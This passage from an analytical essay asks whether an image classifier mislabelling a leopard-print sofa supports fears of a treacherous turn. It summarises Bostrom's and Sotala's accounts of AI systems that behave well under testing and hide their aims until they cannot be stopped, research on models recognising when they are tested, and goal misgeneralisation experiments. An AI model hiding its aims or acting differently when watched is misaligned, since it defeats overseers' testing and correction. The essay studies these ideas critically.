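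People and networks should be compared on the rise in "big cat" answers that the print causes. If people at 40 milliseconds call 30 per cent of the leopard-print couches big cats, and 5 per cent of the plain ones, the rise is 25 points. The defender would win the bet if people's rise was close to the networks', exceeded the rise for the broken-up pattern, and shrank with longer displays. If short displays only made people guess, their wrong answers would be spread over the whole list, and they would misidentify plain couches as often as leopard-print ones.

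## Whether the error is evidence of a treacherous turn

The LessWrong commenter who brought up the sofa error thought it made the treacherous turn more believable. Whether they were right depends on what a treacherous turn involves besides a good test score and a later failure.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines decades in which automation gets safer as it gets smarter (*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*). Driverless vehicles crash less and military robots cause less collateral damage, so people conclude that a smarter AI is a safer one. Researchers then build a far more general system and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from doing harm. It cooperates more as its intelligence grows, so they let it out, and it turns on them.

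They drew the wrong conclusion from the tests. A system whose aims conflict with its makers' has a reason to cooperate while they can shut it down, and the better it understands its position, the better it will behave. We should therefore expect good conduct in the sandbox from both a friendly system and a hostile one that can wait.

Bostrom adds that an AI can make a treacherous turn without having planned it from the start. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Later the AI becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it may hide this idea until nobody can stop it.

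The sponsor story is the most similar to the sofa error. In both, the system does what people wanted in every case that comes up in testing, but not in a case that comes up later. The AI in the story finds that case itself, by searching for better ways to reach its goal. CaffeNet wasn't searching for anything, and Khurshudov found the sofa.

### Sotala's version

The essay discussed in the LessWrong thread was a reply to *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, in which Loosemore attacked stories about an AI that is built to make people happy and puts everyone on a drip of pleasure drugs. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, accepts the core of the criticism, which is that an AI that ignored so much context would have failed much simpler requests long before, for instance by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks. A dangerous AI would have to pass its tests and still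 have the wrong values.

Sotala calls his version of the treacherous turn the Deceptive Turn Thesis. An AI whose values differ from ours might realise that we would change its values if we knew, and so act as if it shared ours while we were testing it. He points out that this thesis needs an explanation of how the AI came to have different values. His candidate is the Degrees of Freedom Thesis, under which an AI could learn human-like values and demonstrate them in testing, but once it became superintelligent, extend them in ways most people would reject.

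Sotala claims only that values are harder for an AI to learn than most concepts, and he gives three possible reasons. First, people may rely on information that an AI lacks, such as empathy. He describes someone with strong psychopathic traits who got on well socially but believed, until a rather late age, that crying was a tactic for winning sympathy. Second, people may behave decently partly because others can punish them. Third, people's values may depend on their needs, so an AI that doesn't eat could come to quite different views about animals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed roughly the opposite, that a system taught human values consistently and thoroughly while it grows to human-level intelligence will very likely hold them. Sotala had become more hopeful partly because learning programs seemed to pick up complicated human concepts as a by-product of simple tasks.

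The sofa is relevant to the Degrees of Freedom Thesis. If the training pictures left open how far "jaguar" extends, the network extended it in a way that people reject. That is a small example, and it concerns furniture instead of values, but it is the right kind of example. The Deceptive Turn Thesis is another matter. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(sofa error | AI systems will deceive) / P(sofa error | they won't)

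A network that relies on fur patterns would mislabel the sofa whether or not later systems ever hide their aims. The error is about equally likely in either case, so it should not change the odds of a treacherous turn.

### What a classifier lacks

A system can deceive its testers in the way Bostrom describes only if it has an aim it can pursue over time, can tell a test from real use, and expects that revealing its aim now would keep it from achieving that aim. CaffeNet meets none of these conditions, and it keeps no information from one picture to the next.

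If Khurshudov's photograph had been in the ImageNet test set, prepared in the same way, CaffeNet would have given the same answer and the testers would have counted the error. Better test pictures are therefore enough to expose this kind of failure. They may not expose a deceptive system, which can pass a test that includes the very cases it would otherwise fail, because it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

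Recognising where an input comes from isn't enough for deception either. The pneumonia network could identify which hospital had taken a scan, but it used this only to predict the diagnosis.

Current language models can recognise tests to some extent. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about which kind it was, and the share of "test" answers became the transcript's score. Each model's result was an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

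The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. OpenAI's scores, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83.

These figures may be somewhat inaccurate because the models' answers also depended on which AI system had written the replies in a transcript. All the models tended to rate Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of other systems, and the reported scores don't correct for this. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so their results measure an ability, not whether a model would think about tests unprompted or act on its conclusion. They cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-relevant behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such signals exist in all six openly available models it examined. A model that can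 recognise tests need not have a hidden aim, but it has one of the things deception requires, which CaffeNet lacks.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

A system can also pursue the wrong aim without deceiving anybody. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies this in agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. It distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than what earned the reward, from capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible.

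One of their agents learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just two per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, as Khurshudov would have predicted for leopard-print sofas.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed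 it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when nothing is wrong with the reward, from misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want. Bostrom's sponsor story is misspecification. The sofa error is closer to misgeneralisation, because the correct label under ImageNet's own rule would have been "couch".

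### Whether a label can reveal a goal

It is less clear that the sofa error is a failure of goal rather than capability. Shah and colleagues define a failure of goal in a way that covers any learning system, whether or not it wants anything. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little retraining or prompting would get it to perform well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal, which in their examples is a non-trivial task that the system does nearly as well as possible.

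CaffeNet might meet the first condition, given that Hermann and colleagues found unused shape information in AlexNet. For the second condition, the obvious candidate is "name the animal whose coat is in the picture". To establish that CaffeNet does this, we would need to test it on many objects in leopard, tiger and zebra print, not just one sofa, and it would have to name the right animal nearly every time.

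Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why the question is easier for agents. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape, much as CaffeNet apparently followed print over shape. The researchers could tell that the agent had kept its skills because it still found its way through the maze. A classifier produces no comparable behaviour to inspect, so the answer "jaguar" could come from a network that is good at recognising animal coats or from one that failed to find the couch.

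Their formal test for a goal depends on such routes. It compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent were heading for some goal with the path's probability if the agent had no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and one that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. A path provides more evidence than a label because each of its many moves adds some, and a label is only one move. Testing thousands of pictures would help, but any consistent set of answers will fit some labelling rule, such as "jaguar or jaguar-patterned". Langosco and colleagues say that the two failures are difficult to separate in supervised learning, which is how classifiers learn, and cite the dispute over adversarial examples as an instance.

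The answer also matters less for a classifier than for an agent. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do far more damage than one that gets stuck, but a classifier that mislabels a sofa gives a furniture shop one wrong label in either case.

### Whether learned categories will stay strange

Even without deception, the sofa error might be an early sign that AI systems form categories unlike ours. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against "magical categories", simple words that seem to specify everything a plan for a safe AI needs. An AI trained on examples of smiling people might learn a category that also includes tiny molecular smiley faces. People would reject these at once, but that judgement depends on much else that they value, and he doubted that any set of training examples could convey it all.

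Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, states the worry in terms of image classifiers. Adversarial examples suggest that a network trained to recognise birds has learned a "squiggly alien set" that includes obvious non-birds and leaves out obvious birds. Davis quotes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky predicted that ordinary training methods would keep producing such squiggles, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that training a network on adversarial examples would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data.

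Davis leans tentatively towards Christiano's side because of later evidence. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained networks to resist small changes to pictures, then looked for somewhat larger changes that would still fool them. The changes they found also altered what people saw, while random changes of the same size did not. These changes measured at most 30 on a scale where two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. The networks' boundaries between animals were apparently close to people's. One reader objected that such training works only against the kinds of change its designers allow for, and that nobody can list everything a superintelligent system might try.

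A broader reply to Yudkowsky is that learned categories have turned out better than he predicted. Davis cites Katja Grace's observation that image generators produce realistic faces, nostrils included, although nobody wrote a rule about nostrils. Chatbots can also explain why nobody wants molecular smiley faces. A reader in the Sotala thread had answered this kind of reply in 2015, arguing that an AI could fully understand what people mean by happiness and have no motive to bring it about. That is a fair answer about motives, but Yudkowsky had presented the difficulty largely as one of conveying where a category's borders lie, and the success of learned categories does count against that claim.

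The preference for texture may be fading too. A commenter on Davis's post reported a shape bias of 87 per cent for one very large network, compared with 96 per cent for people, but suspected that researchers had been deliberately correcting the texture bias. If so, the improvement is less reassuring about categories where nobody has noticed a fault.

In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, accepted that image classifiers are alien in some sense, since one can label a doctored picture of a gorilla "school bus". Yet they do decently on unfamiliar pictures. An argument that this strangeness will lead to catastrophe must also show that it will appear on the inputs that matter and that it will take the form of seizing power, and the sofa error supports neither claim.

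Someone in the audience objected that a classifier only responds to the pictures it is given, while an advanced AI may search through enormous numbers of options for the one it rates highest. Such a search tends to find cases where the learned category differs from the human one, as the search that produced the evolved fooling images did. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reason to worry. He hopes that a safe system would refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, instead of maximising a score. Somebody whose idea of honesty differs slightly from ours may still be safe to deal with. He acknowledged the old problem that a system might search for a way around its own prohibitions.

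He also thinks that researchers can learn a great deal about how AI systems generalise by training them in one way and testing them in new conditions, provided the systems aren't trying to mislead them. CaffeNet isn't trying to mislead anyone, so testing it on photographs of another hundred patterned sofas would give a fair estimate of how often it makes the mistake. A system that was hiding its aims could pass a hundred more tests without its testers learning anything more about it.
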